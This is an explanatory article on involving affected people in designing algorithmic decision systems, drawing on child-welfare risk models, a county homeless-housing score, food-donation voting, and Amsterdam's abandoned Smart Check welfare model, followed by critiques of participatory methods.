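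Each workshop began with ten minutes on how risk models work. The group then spent an hour on three questions: what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, what the pros and cons of risk models are, and what workers and interventions should be like in an ideal system. Only the second question mentioned software. In a final 20-minute design activity, participants each wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the agencies and shared two of them. The group then made a joint list without having to agree on everything in it.

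Of the 32 people who answered a survey question on whether current risk models would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, eight were neutral and five agreed. Most participants opposed the models because they expected existing problems to get worse. They thought agencies already punished families, especially poor and Black families, instead of supporting them, and that the models would lead to more investigations and entrench racism. A few also argued that the records measure the agency more than the parents. One participant, who had spent 31 years in the system, argued that if a family has six earlier cases, the agency has failed to help it six times. An attorney thought the models "could just as easily be measuring the extent of racism".

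Suppose two families treat their children equally well, but one sees a private doctor and the other relies on a public clinic and a shelter, whose staff must report any suspicion. After five years the child welfare agency has no reports on the first family and six on the second, so a model that counts earlier reports rates the second as riskier. If the agency investigates because of the score, it creates another record. Removing race from the model, as most agencies do, does not change this, and neither does telling the second family how much each report counted. Participants wanted rules on what agencies may use the models for, regular checks for racial bias, and a say for families in the decisions. As Stapleton and colleagues point out, they did not ask for greater transparency about the models.

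They also suggested other uses for the data. Several wanted to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and the people who report families, rather than the families themselves. Two suggested a tool that would show teachers and other mandatory reporters when *not* to make a report, and which support service to call instead. Others wanted to learn and share the strategies of families who had successfully fought the agency. Using risk scores to offer childcare or money was more controversial. Some liked the idea, but others feared that any list of families in need would be used to monitor them. One said, "People can't ask for help without a report."

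Participants made many proposals that required no AI, such as smaller caseloads, better training and giving families the money that agencies spend on software. A caseworker compared the $300 to $400 a month that a mother on welfare receives in California with the $1,000 or more that a foster parent gets.

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these models. Their evidence for what participants thought is strong. Survey answers did not change significantly between the start and end of the workshop, so the sessions had not talked anybody into opposition. But 13 participants came through an organisation for affected parents that also trains parent advocates, and people who feel the agency treated them fairly have less reason to join one. Few participants had grown up in foster care, and nobody was under 18. An adult whom the agency failed to rescue as a child might weigh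 a missed case very differently from a parent it wrongly investigated.

No organisation had commissioned the workshops, so none had to respond. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that agencies have no reason to listen to them, and that researchers who work with an agency may have more influence, but only within narrower limits.

### Comic strips about a housing algorithm

In one US county, the homes that become free can serve fewer than half of the homeless people who need them, so for over two years the county had used software to decide who should come first. The software collects an applicant's records and predicts three events for the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four visits to an emergency room, at least one psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and at least one jail booking. It turns the predictions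 into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the applicant's waiting list.

For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services* (2023), Kuo, Jones and colleagues wanted to discuss a county's AI system with people who knew nothing about AI, might have difficulty reading, and might not speak freely in front of county staff. They adapted comicboarding, a technique in which participants help complete a partly drawn comic strip. They drew eight strips, one for each stage of building the system, from defining the problem to collecting feedback. They took the content from the county's technical reports and checked it with the county.

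They met each participant alone and went through every strip in the same way:

1. The opening panels show a situation that leads to a design decision. The main character has no stated gender, and participants can talk about this character instead of themselves.
2. The next panel is blank and has an open question, which the participant answers.
3. The researcher shares a few anonymous answers from earlier participants, including people from other groups, and the participant agrees, objects or adds to them.
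4. The researcher reveals the last panel, which shows what the county actually did, and the participant compares it with their own idea.

In the strip about the model, for example, participants say what they would look at before the last panel shows which events the county uses to measure the harm of being homeless. This order avoids a weakness of the loan applicants' second workshop, in which people commented on screens that already contained weights. The third step lets an unhoused person disagree with a county worker without meeting them. It also gives the researchers some influence, because they pick the answers to share.

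The 21 participants were 12 people who were or had been homeless, five staff of nonprofit services and four county workers. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, and each participant received $60.

They objected that all three events are expensive for the public, and a service provider said the model seemed to measure "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people. A county worker described somebody who visits the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. That person's health has probably worsened, but the records look better. Free clinics keep no records that the county could use. A young woman who is newly homeless and alone on the street may be in great danger yet get one of the lowest scores.

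One service provider asked how the system could be fair without considering race, while an unhoused Black participant thought race should make no difference because "everybody has their battles". Some participants objected to ranking people for housing at all.

This system also shows that an explanation can be accurate but useless. A counterfactual for someone with a low score might be that more hospital visits or a spell in jail would have raised it. A refused loan applicant would at least want to follow advice such as "two more years in the job". For this system, the sensible response to a counterfactual like the one about hospital or jail is to change what the model predicts.

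Participants mostly asked for a way to keep giving feedback. Under the county's previous questionnaire, service providers could discuss at least once a year whether to add questions. They said these conversations stopped after the county introduced the algorithm, and that the county's regular feedback sessions typically avoided anything that seemed too technical. Participants also wanted staff to have the training and authority to overrule the score. County workers could run an alternative assessment or file a special request, but their superiors discouraged both. One worker had to fight for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored three.

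The immediate effects that Kuo and colleagues describe were steps that participants took or planned to take. Some service providers contacted the county about problems they had noticed. An unhoused woman who had learned that the score depended on official records planned to send in up-to-date medical documents. A county worker, whose supervisor had passed on the developers' advice not to ask "what's in the sausage", decided to be more open with people about their score and what it made them eligible for. She did so because she had finally learned how the system worked, which is the kind of result that organisers of workshops on explanations hope for.

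### Turning choices into votes on food donations

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, is a method that takes the task as given and lets the people concerned determine the rule for doing it. Lee and colleagues developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations that hand it out. Each time a donor offers food, somebody has to decide which organisation gets it. The nearest one is easier for the volunteer but may not serve the people in greatest need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff all took part.

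The method first establishes which features matter, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area and how long ago the organisation last received food. Each participant then sees pairs of possible recipients that differ on these features and chooses one from each pair. Software uses these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gives to each feature. Participants can also write down their own scoring rule. They then look at how the resulting models behave and choose the one that represents them best.

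When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three possible recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none.

| | Pantry A | Pantry B | Pantry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Poverty rate in the area | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Weeks since last donation | 1 | 4 | 6 |
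| Volunteer's model | 1st (2 points) | 3rd (0) | 2nd (1) |
| Recipient organisation's model | 3rd (0) | 1st (2) | 2nd (1) |
| Staff member's model | 3rd (0) | 2nd (1) | 1st (2) |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The volunteer's choices implied that every ten minutes of driving subtracted two points and every ten percentage points of poverty added one, so pantry A scores 0, C scores −1 and B scores −2. The recipient organisation cared mostly about poverty, and the staff member mostly about how long a pantry had waited. Pantry C wins because none of the models ranked it last, although only one ranked it first. A Borda count favours this kind of compromise, which suits an organisation that needs to keep all its volunteers, donors and recipients.

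According to Lee and colleagues, participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved both the distribution of donations and the fairness of the procedure. The process also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. Participants only had to choose, whereas the Glasgow participants who wrote criteria for credit scoring had to express their ideas as rules. The resulting ranking rule can also be used without a developer having to translate it.

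Pairwise voting only lets people choose between the options offered. Kuo and colleagues note that voting methods limit people to answers a computer can process and may give them no chance to ask whether the algorithm solves the right problem. A pantry that thinks the charity should collect more food, or pay its drivers, cannot say so by choosing between A and B. Somebody must also decide how many votes each group gets. If volunteers outnumber recipients ten to one and each person's model counts equally, the volunteers' preference for short drives will usually prevail.

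### Smart Check and the council that said no

Amsterdam is the best documented case of affected people telling an organisation to stop. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen applications for welfare benefits. Until then, caseworkers had picked out suspicious applications for investigators, who may request bank statements or visit people's homes. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that analysed the model. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports, citing a city official, that more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong.

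The city wanted a model that flagged fewer people and was right more often. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, did not approve it. City staff first presented the project to the council in autumn 2021, explaining the data, the bias tests and the effect on the work of the benefits office. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, remembers that the council wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

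In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that the model used features it considered discriminatory, such as year of birth, that the city would process everybody's personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities, and that it was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, so the city would score 1,000 people to find about 30. A better explanation of the score would not answer the objection about personal data, because the city would still process the data of the other 970.

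The city removed age and other features that might discriminate, leaving 15 in the model, and carried on. The council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because he thinks its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one, because the national tax and benefits scandal had revealed a few years earlier that the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm.

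Taking out the sensitive features did not make the model neutral. When the city tried it on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, it wrongly flagged some groups much more often than others. How unequal it was depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everybody in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
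| Wrongly flagged, out of everybody in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage, and the fourth shows the reverse. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To reduce the gap, it gave less weight in training to past cases of non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation, and more weight to those whose files had not. The gap on the second measure almost disappeared, but the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew on the fourth, and the gap between full-time parents and everybody else grew on the third.

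In spring and summer 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, was hardly better at finding those who deserved investigation, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than men and foreigners. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain than the extra flags, which Lighthouse Reports attributes to a threshold that was too low. Over half the training cases had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among real applicants.

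The city's final evaluation was more favourable. It found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, though the bias analysis was inconclusive. But Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworkers' choices from the same months to compare it with.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. That month an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had recommended stopping. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

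The council's objections to particular features changed the model at once, but its advice to stop had no effect for 20 months, and the city stopped when its own figures looked bad. The city fairly says that citizen participation played a crucial role and that the politicians' final concerns matched the council's.

Running the pilot anyway was arguably justified, because it tested the council's fears and the city's analysis showed that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping meant going back to the caseworkers' process. Van der Vliet was not surprised by either result. She and other advocates had wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork that recipients must submit and the distrust they experience. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are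 entitled to benefits but have not applied, which resembles what the American parents and caseworkers wanted from child welfare data.

Amsterdam's city government abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly, according to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The notice does not mention Smart Check. A new advisory council has up to twelve seats, and under its rules the city aims to give at least six of them to clients or client organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

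### What the public notice says now

Smart Check also has a public explanation in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's online list of algorithms. *Researchworthiness*, the register's entry, describes the data the model used and marks the model as out of use. The entry was last updated in September 2025, nearly two years after the project ended. Yet it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than staff do. These claims reflect the city's hopes before the pilot. The entry mentions neither the pilot's results nor the council's advice, which changed the model's features.

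One way to get such notices changed is to include the people who write them in the workshops. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers worked on a city's algorithm register with municipal staff, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations. The staff included the people who publish and maintain the entries and the manager of the software being examined. Participants first got to know the register and the software, then mapped the wider system around them. An editor who sees an ombudsman fail to find an answer in an entry can correct the entry the same week. People subject to the decisions were not one of the three groups, so the method would need to include them too to show what a refused applicant looks for in a notice.

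### When participants can say no

The sessions differed in whether participants could reject the system, and their results differ accordingly.

| Sessions | Could participants reject the system? | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, child protection | No, the scenarios concerned design choices | Discomfort, and advice on transparency and communication |
| WeBuildAI, food donations | No, they chose between recipients | A rule for ranking recipients |
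| Kuo and colleagues, housing | Partly, since the strips began with the problem itself | Changes to the predicted events, the data and staff powers, and some objections to ranking people |
| Stapleton and colleagues, child protection | Yes, but no agency had agreed to act on it | Mostly opposition, other uses for the data, and conditions in case agencies go ahead |
| Participation Council, welfare | Yes, as advice | A call to stop, with specific faults |

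The two child protection studies are the closest comparison. Both included families and agency workers, and participants in both raised biased data and distrust of the agency. In the study that asked about design, the distrust appears as low comfort with algorithms, which an agency can try to improve. In the study that asked whether to use the models, the same distrust became a reason not to use them. The studies also differ in year, location and recruitment, so the questions they asked cannot account for the whole difference. But survey answers in the second study stayed steady, which suggests that participants already held these views and that design scenarios would have given them little room to express them.

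Some familiar requests may therefore be milder forms of an objection to the system itself. In interviews about contesting a decision, the Amsterdam holiday landlords asked for reasons and a human reviewer. If the researchers had also asked whether the city should score homes at all, some might have said no. An agency that hears only the milder request could add a reviewer and find that people trust it no more than before. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises survey research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome benefit recipients' rejection of it. In the Delft experiment, a right to appeal clearly made a loan decision seem fairer, but those participants were reading about a stranger's loan, whereas benefit recipients depend on the welfare office for their income.

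The evidence suggests that people who are free to reject a system still contribute detailed requirements. Participants who opposed risk models still specified that agencies should leave out postcodes, test for racial bias before and after introducing a model, and never automate the decision. The Participation Council called for an end to the project, and in the same advice named year of birth as a fault. Organisations can lose such contributions later if they adopt the details but ignore the objection to the system itself. The council stopped cooperating after six months, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without tangible results can wear participants out.

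A refusal is still not necessarily right. It can come from people who would reject any tool from that agency, and it leaves the agency's previous process in place, which in Amsterdam was also biased. The people at the workshop may also lack the power to block the tool. Stapleton and colleagues recall that parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, blocked an algorithm meant to predict which children would get into trouble with the law, but they did so by organising against it, not by attending a workshop.

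Asking people who refuse a system what would change their minds can make their refusal more specific. Van der Vliet's question about advantage or disadvantage is close to a test. Before building anything, the city could have agreed with the council on how many needless investigations the model had to prevent and how large a gap between groups would end the project. The city had goals of this kind for the pilot and stopped when it missed them, but the council had no part in deciding whether missing them would be enough to stop.

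## Arguments and reviews about the method

Amsterdam's Participation Council could tell the city what was wrong with Smart Check, but the city decided how to respond. Few people who help design AI systems have more authority than that. Critics think this limited authority undermines the whole exercise, while some researchers who run co-design workshops accept it because they think limited input is better than none.

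### Why ask affected people at all

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) compared nine traditions of involving people in decisions, from workplace design to citizens' deliberation. They found much the same two reasons for involving people as in the Scandinavian projects: affected people know things that improve the result, and they should have a say in what governs their lives.

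Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) make a practical case for participation in *Power to the People?*. They argue that projects without affected people's knowledge rely only on the views of experts and elites, and fail as a result. However, Delgado and colleagues point out that a better outcome may be one that suits the people affected, or one that brings the designers more profit or legitimacy. For example, a bank whose customers helped write a gentler refusal letter might get fewer complaints while refusing exactly the same people.

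The moral reason for co-design, that affected people should have a say, holds even if the system gets no better. But a workshop with 12 of a bank's customers gives a say only to those 12, whom the other customers did not choose and cannot replace. Birhane and colleagues therefore insist that sessions convened by companies cannot substitute for democratic politics, especially where the state can use force. On this view, a workshop could reasonably decide how a bank words its refusals, but parliaments and courts should decide whether lenders may use nationality.

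### Participants advise and organisers decide

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to hide that they exploit or ignore people. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes the unpaid labour people do for image recognition when they click on pictures to prove they are human. Consultation means short projects in which designers ask people for their views and then leave. Justice requires long partnerships that benefit both sides. By this standard, two online sessions with loan applicants count as consultation, even if the researchers listened carefully.

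Sloane and colleagues also argue that companies may pay for consultation while developing a product, but expect to sell it in new places without paying for more. A refusal screen shaped by customers in Glasgow could then be shown to customers in Warsaw who were never consulted.

The complaint that participation can leave power unchanged is older than AI. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder and wrote that it is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" without a redistribution of power. Birhane and colleagues recall that British colonial administrations in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs, which made outside rule look like local participation. They place co-design in the middle of their own scale, because participants can discuss and change a product only within bounds set by its designers and cannot ask whether it should exist.

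Delgado and colleagues tested the complaint by reviewing 80 papers whose authors had used participatory methods to design AI systems.

| What participants could do, or how they took part | Projects |
|---|---|
| Help to shape the user interface | 80 of 80 |
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 of 80 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 of 80 |
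| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 of 80 |
| Join because the project leaders had chosen them | 74 of 80 |
| Stay involved for the whole life of the project | 3 of 80 |

Of the 80 projects, 68 collected people's preferences or values, and in 57 of those the project team met these people only once. None of the 80 projects had participants discuss early on how the participation itself should work.

The zero in the fourth row is less serious than it looks, because Delgado and colleagues included only papers that describe the design of an AI system. Their review would miss a group that persuaded a city not to build one. The low figures for purpose and model are harder to explain, because these projects did design something and mostly limited participants to the interface. Explanations are part of the interface, so people who co-design them are working on the one part that every project was willing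 to open to participants.

Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 of the researchers who ran these projects. In their defence, the researchers described deadlines, managers' targets, short grants and universities that reward quick publication. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Two hours might be enough to catch a sentence that would have misled thousands of applicants.

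Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none, because it can take people's time and knowledge without giving anything back, strengthen those who already have the most influence, or replace a fuller process. Which view is right depends on what would have happened otherwise. The two hours are a gain if the bank would have asked nobody, but customers are worse off if the bank uses them to tell a regulator that it has consulted its customers, and so avoids a longer inquiry. Delgado and colleagues measured how much authority people had, not how often sessions did harm, so their figures can't show which case is more common. They do not think every project should hand over control, but they ask organisers to decide how much say people will have and to be open about it.

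Birhane and colleagues describe a community with real control. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language. The community then refused to give the recordings to companies, because it wanted Māori to build any resulting tools and to be the first to benefit from them. It could refuse because it held data that developers needed. Loan applicants hold neither the data nor the model, so they have influence only as long as the bank chooses to listen.

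The newest review, *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026), analysed 26 papers from 2019 to 2025. Eighteen concentrate on defining the problem, the stage at which people can still question a system's purpose. That looks more encouraging, but the sample is favourable because the reviewers selected papers that mention justice in the abstract. It includes the paper by Sloane and colleagues, and ten of the 26 mainly offer theory or methods. Even in this sample, the most common relationship with participants, in ten papers, was an exchange of information to guide the design. Five papers practised or recommended an equal partnership, and only eight stated how the researchers' own backgrounds affected the work.

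### Wishes that are not on the list

In 2011, San Francisco's school district introduced an algorithm to assign children to schools. Families could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked, and the software followed their rankings as far as places allowed. Despite this choice, by 2018 families were so dissatisfied, and the schools still so segregated, that the district voted to redesign the system.

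Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, interviewed parents and read the district's policy documents to find out why. They argue that a ranking shows which available options a family prefers, but not what it would have wanted instead. Some parents had no car and no school bus, so schools across the city were not real choices for them. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in underserved neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good education. A family that agreed could not say so on the form, and if it ranked a distant school first, the software recorded that as a wish to go there.

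The same thing can happen in research on explanations. In the Delft study of loan refusals, for example, people compared five kinds of explanation, none of which was a conversation with a member of staff. A vote on the eight fairness metrics alone would also have produced a clear winner, but it would have missed the rules about procedure that the Glasgow participants wrote once they could phrase their own criteria.

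Robertson and Salehi still call preferences a useful signal, and they think that collecting them can build trust where participants have roughly equal power and resources. Lists have an advantage over open questions because they can raise points that people had not thought of, as the experts' list did in Vienna.

Robertson and Salehi suggest asking families how much they care about features such as distance or language programmes, instead of asking them to rank schools. Families could also comment on the rules, such as whether siblings or neighbours get priority. Somebody must still choose which features and rules to list, so Robertson and Salehi want the community to discuss that choice too. They also want families to be able to see the consequences. Families had no tool for this in 2014, when a doctoral student's simulations showed district officials that giving local children higher priority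 would work against equal access, and the officials rejected the change.

A workshop on loan refusals could apply the same lesson with little extra work. The organisers would ask an open question before showing any options, ask afterwards what the options left out, and report the answers that fit none of the options alongside the votes.

### Too few people, or the wrong ones

A tool designed with five people may suit only those five. Suppose one in ten refused applicants has a problem the others do not, such as a wrong entry in the bank's records. If the organisers pick participants from this group at random, the chance that none of *n* participants has the problem is 0.9 to the power of *n*, which is 59% for five people, 28% for 12 and 4% for 30.

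Stumpf and colleagues accept the danger and reply that a wider test must always follow the workshops, as their online trial with 388 people did. The trial produced findings that 12 people could not have produced, including that as many participants made the model less equal as made it more equal. It also reached more people without degrees, a group the workshops had mostly missed. Only 146 of the 388 had a degree, while most workshop participants did.

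The trial's sample was also skewed, since 256 of the 388 participants were men. More importantly, the calculation above assumes random selection. If the organisers recruit among their acquaintances, and none of them has ever had a wrong entry in a bank's records, the chance of missing the problem is 100% however many they invite. A larger test will miss it too if it leaves out the same people. Users in the test may ignore a panel or misread a label, and they can say what else they want, but they cannot report the needs of people who were never there. A wider test therefore makes up for small numbers, but it makes up for poor recruitment only if the organisers look for the people whom the workshops left out and are willing to reopen the design if those people ask for something new.

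The number of participants may also matter less than critics think. Munarini (2025), in *When no one shows up (at first)*, describes workshops on equity in automated hiring. Ten young people registered for one of them, but only one was there at the start. Three more arrived within forty minutes, two of whom had not registered. The four differed in gender, profession and part of the world, and Munarini replaced the small-group exercises with a single group conversation. They spoke at length about their own experiences, and Munarini concludes that diversity matters more than attendance.

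A four-person workshop can plausibly identify needs, since one person with a wrong record is enough to raise the problem. It is much weaker for setting priorities, because four people cannot show whether a need is common. The evidence is also an organiser's reflection on a session that nearly failed, and it does not compare the group's proposals with those of larger groups.

### Teaching people before asking them

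A researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that community members "do not know how to discuss these issues" unless someone has explained the effects of design choices to them. Organisers therefore usually begin by teaching, and participants may then repeat what they have just learned.

Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) discuss their own influence on participants in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*. They ran two workshops, with eight and six members of the public, who built models of future AI agents from Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper. The researchers opened with a short introduction to AI that included good and bad examples. They ask whether a team from a computer science department can be objective about AI, and answer, "No. Of course not." Their remedy is reflexivity, in which researchers examine their own influence and try to reduce it.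 This is honest, but researchers can know that they may be steering people without knowing in which direction or how far.

Munarini's ten-minute introduction covered exaggerated claims about AI, biased algorithms and companies that talk about ethics to avoid regulation. Its examples included job advertisements that had discriminated by gender and, for balance, a chatbot that a South African organisation had designed with participatory methods. It also raised "Question Zero", whether anyone needs AI for the task. Participants then proposed safeguards for an invented hiring tool called ARIA, for instance that candidates should be able to take the same interview in different formats. Any introduction influences what participants propose. People who have just heard about discriminatory advertisements will probably look for discrimination, and an introduction by a company that sells hiring software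 would push them the other way. Leaving out Question Zero would suggest that somebody had already answered it.

Some theorists of deliberation would say that the worry is misplaced, because people are supposed to change their minds when they learn something. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked on a system for allocating resources, found that participants' priorities often changed a great deal during the sessions. A participant might at first want resources close to home, then wonder whether poverty should count for more. It would be odd to treat the first answer as the real one merely because it came first.

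Organisers can ask people both before and after the lesson, much as researchers did in Vienna and in the child welfare workshops. Which answer to use depends on the requirement. A refused applicant reads the bank's letter without having had a lesson, so its wording should depend on what confuses people beforehand. Deciding how large a gap between groups is tolerable takes considered judgement, so the later answer is the better guide for that requirement.

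### Prejudice and disagreement among participants

Affected people can be as prejudiced as anyone else. White, well-off parents in San Francisco told Robertson and Salehi that their peers strongly preferred a small set of schools they considered the best, which often had more white, well-off pupils. Parents relied on one another for information, so the preference spread. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. A bank that did whatever its customers asked could likewise set a stricter pass mark for foreigners.

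The usual reply to concerns about prejudice in workshops is that they are one source of input among several. Discrimination law limits what a bank may do regardless of what a workshop recommends, statisticians can calculate whom a proposal would hurt, and other groups of customers can object. Relying on caseworkers instead would not avoid prejudice, since Amsterdam's caseworkers also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

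The reply is sound, but it leaves the final decision to whoever weighs the sources, normally the organisation. A bank could dismiss an awkward request as prejudice and accept a convenient one as what its customers want. Requiring the bank to give written reasons for every request it rejects would make this harder.

Participants also have conflicting interests. If the model gives less weight to time in the current job, people who have just changed jobs gain and those who have stayed for twenty years may lose. Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power, and want organisers to plan how people can disagree. Sloane and colleagues note that part of the participatory design tradition values friction over consensus. For a developer, "eight wanted age removed, and the four who wanted it kept were all over 60" is more useful than "participants wanted age removed",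 because it shows who expects to lose and the developer can check whether they are right.

### Recruitment, payment and a promise about what can change

Organisers can start recruiting by asking who would be harmed if the system went wrong, and then approach organisations that those people run. Only six of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed relied on relationships with communities to find participants, and Lupetti and colleagues found that community-led groups seldom take part. Some projects use stand-ins for the people affected, such as teachers playing children or actors playing patients. Delgado and colleagues warn that stand-ins may not know what they are leaving out.

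Munarini recommends holding workshops within larger events, which attracted 14 and 11 people to the other two sessions. This improves attendance, but mostly reaches people who were already going to the event. Birhane and colleagues note that those typically excluded are the worst off, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or lack the right connections. Robertson and Salehi's advice to keep sessions short and help with transport and childcare would probably help these people more than holding workshops at events.

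Sloane and colleagues argue that people whose labour improves AI systems should be asked for consent, allowed to opt out and offered pay. The same reasoning applies to a workshop that improves a bank's product. The loan applicants received £40 for four hours, while Munarini's participants received nothing. Lupetti and colleagues report that taking part can add to people's workload and emotional strain, and Schneiders and colleagues ask what participants should gain beyond a voucher. One of Munarini's participants later helped run the next workshop as a volunteer, which gave that person some influence over the process.

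Participants also need to find out what happened to their ideas. At a third workshop, 43 officials, AI experts and others judged whether the 14 models from Schneiders and colleagues' first two workshops were feasible. The people who had made the models were not there, and the researchers now think they should be involved throughout. Reporting back can conflict with privacy. Munarini collected no names or email addresses so that people wary of surveillance would feel able to come, but this made it impossible to send reminders. The youth organisation that helped with the workshop agreed to post later results on social media instead.

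Finally, organisers can state beforehand which decisions are open. Birhane and colleagues list questions for this purpose, including whether participants can question the product's existence, change decisions from earlier stages and withdraw without harm. A bank's answers might look like this invented example:

| Decision | What participants can do | What the bank promises |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order of the refusal letter | Decide, within the law | To use the version they agree on |
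| Features in the scoring model | Object to any of them | To remove the feature or give written reasons for keeping it |
| Largest acceptable gap between groups | Recommend a figure | To publish it beside the figure the bank adopts |
| Whether to score applicants at all | Object | To put the objection to the board before launch |

A table like this takes the bank little effort to make and prevents a common disappointment, where people spend an evening arguing against the model and then learn that only the letter was open to change. The bank could also bring a draft to the first meeting, so that participants can argue about the middle column before they start on the letter.
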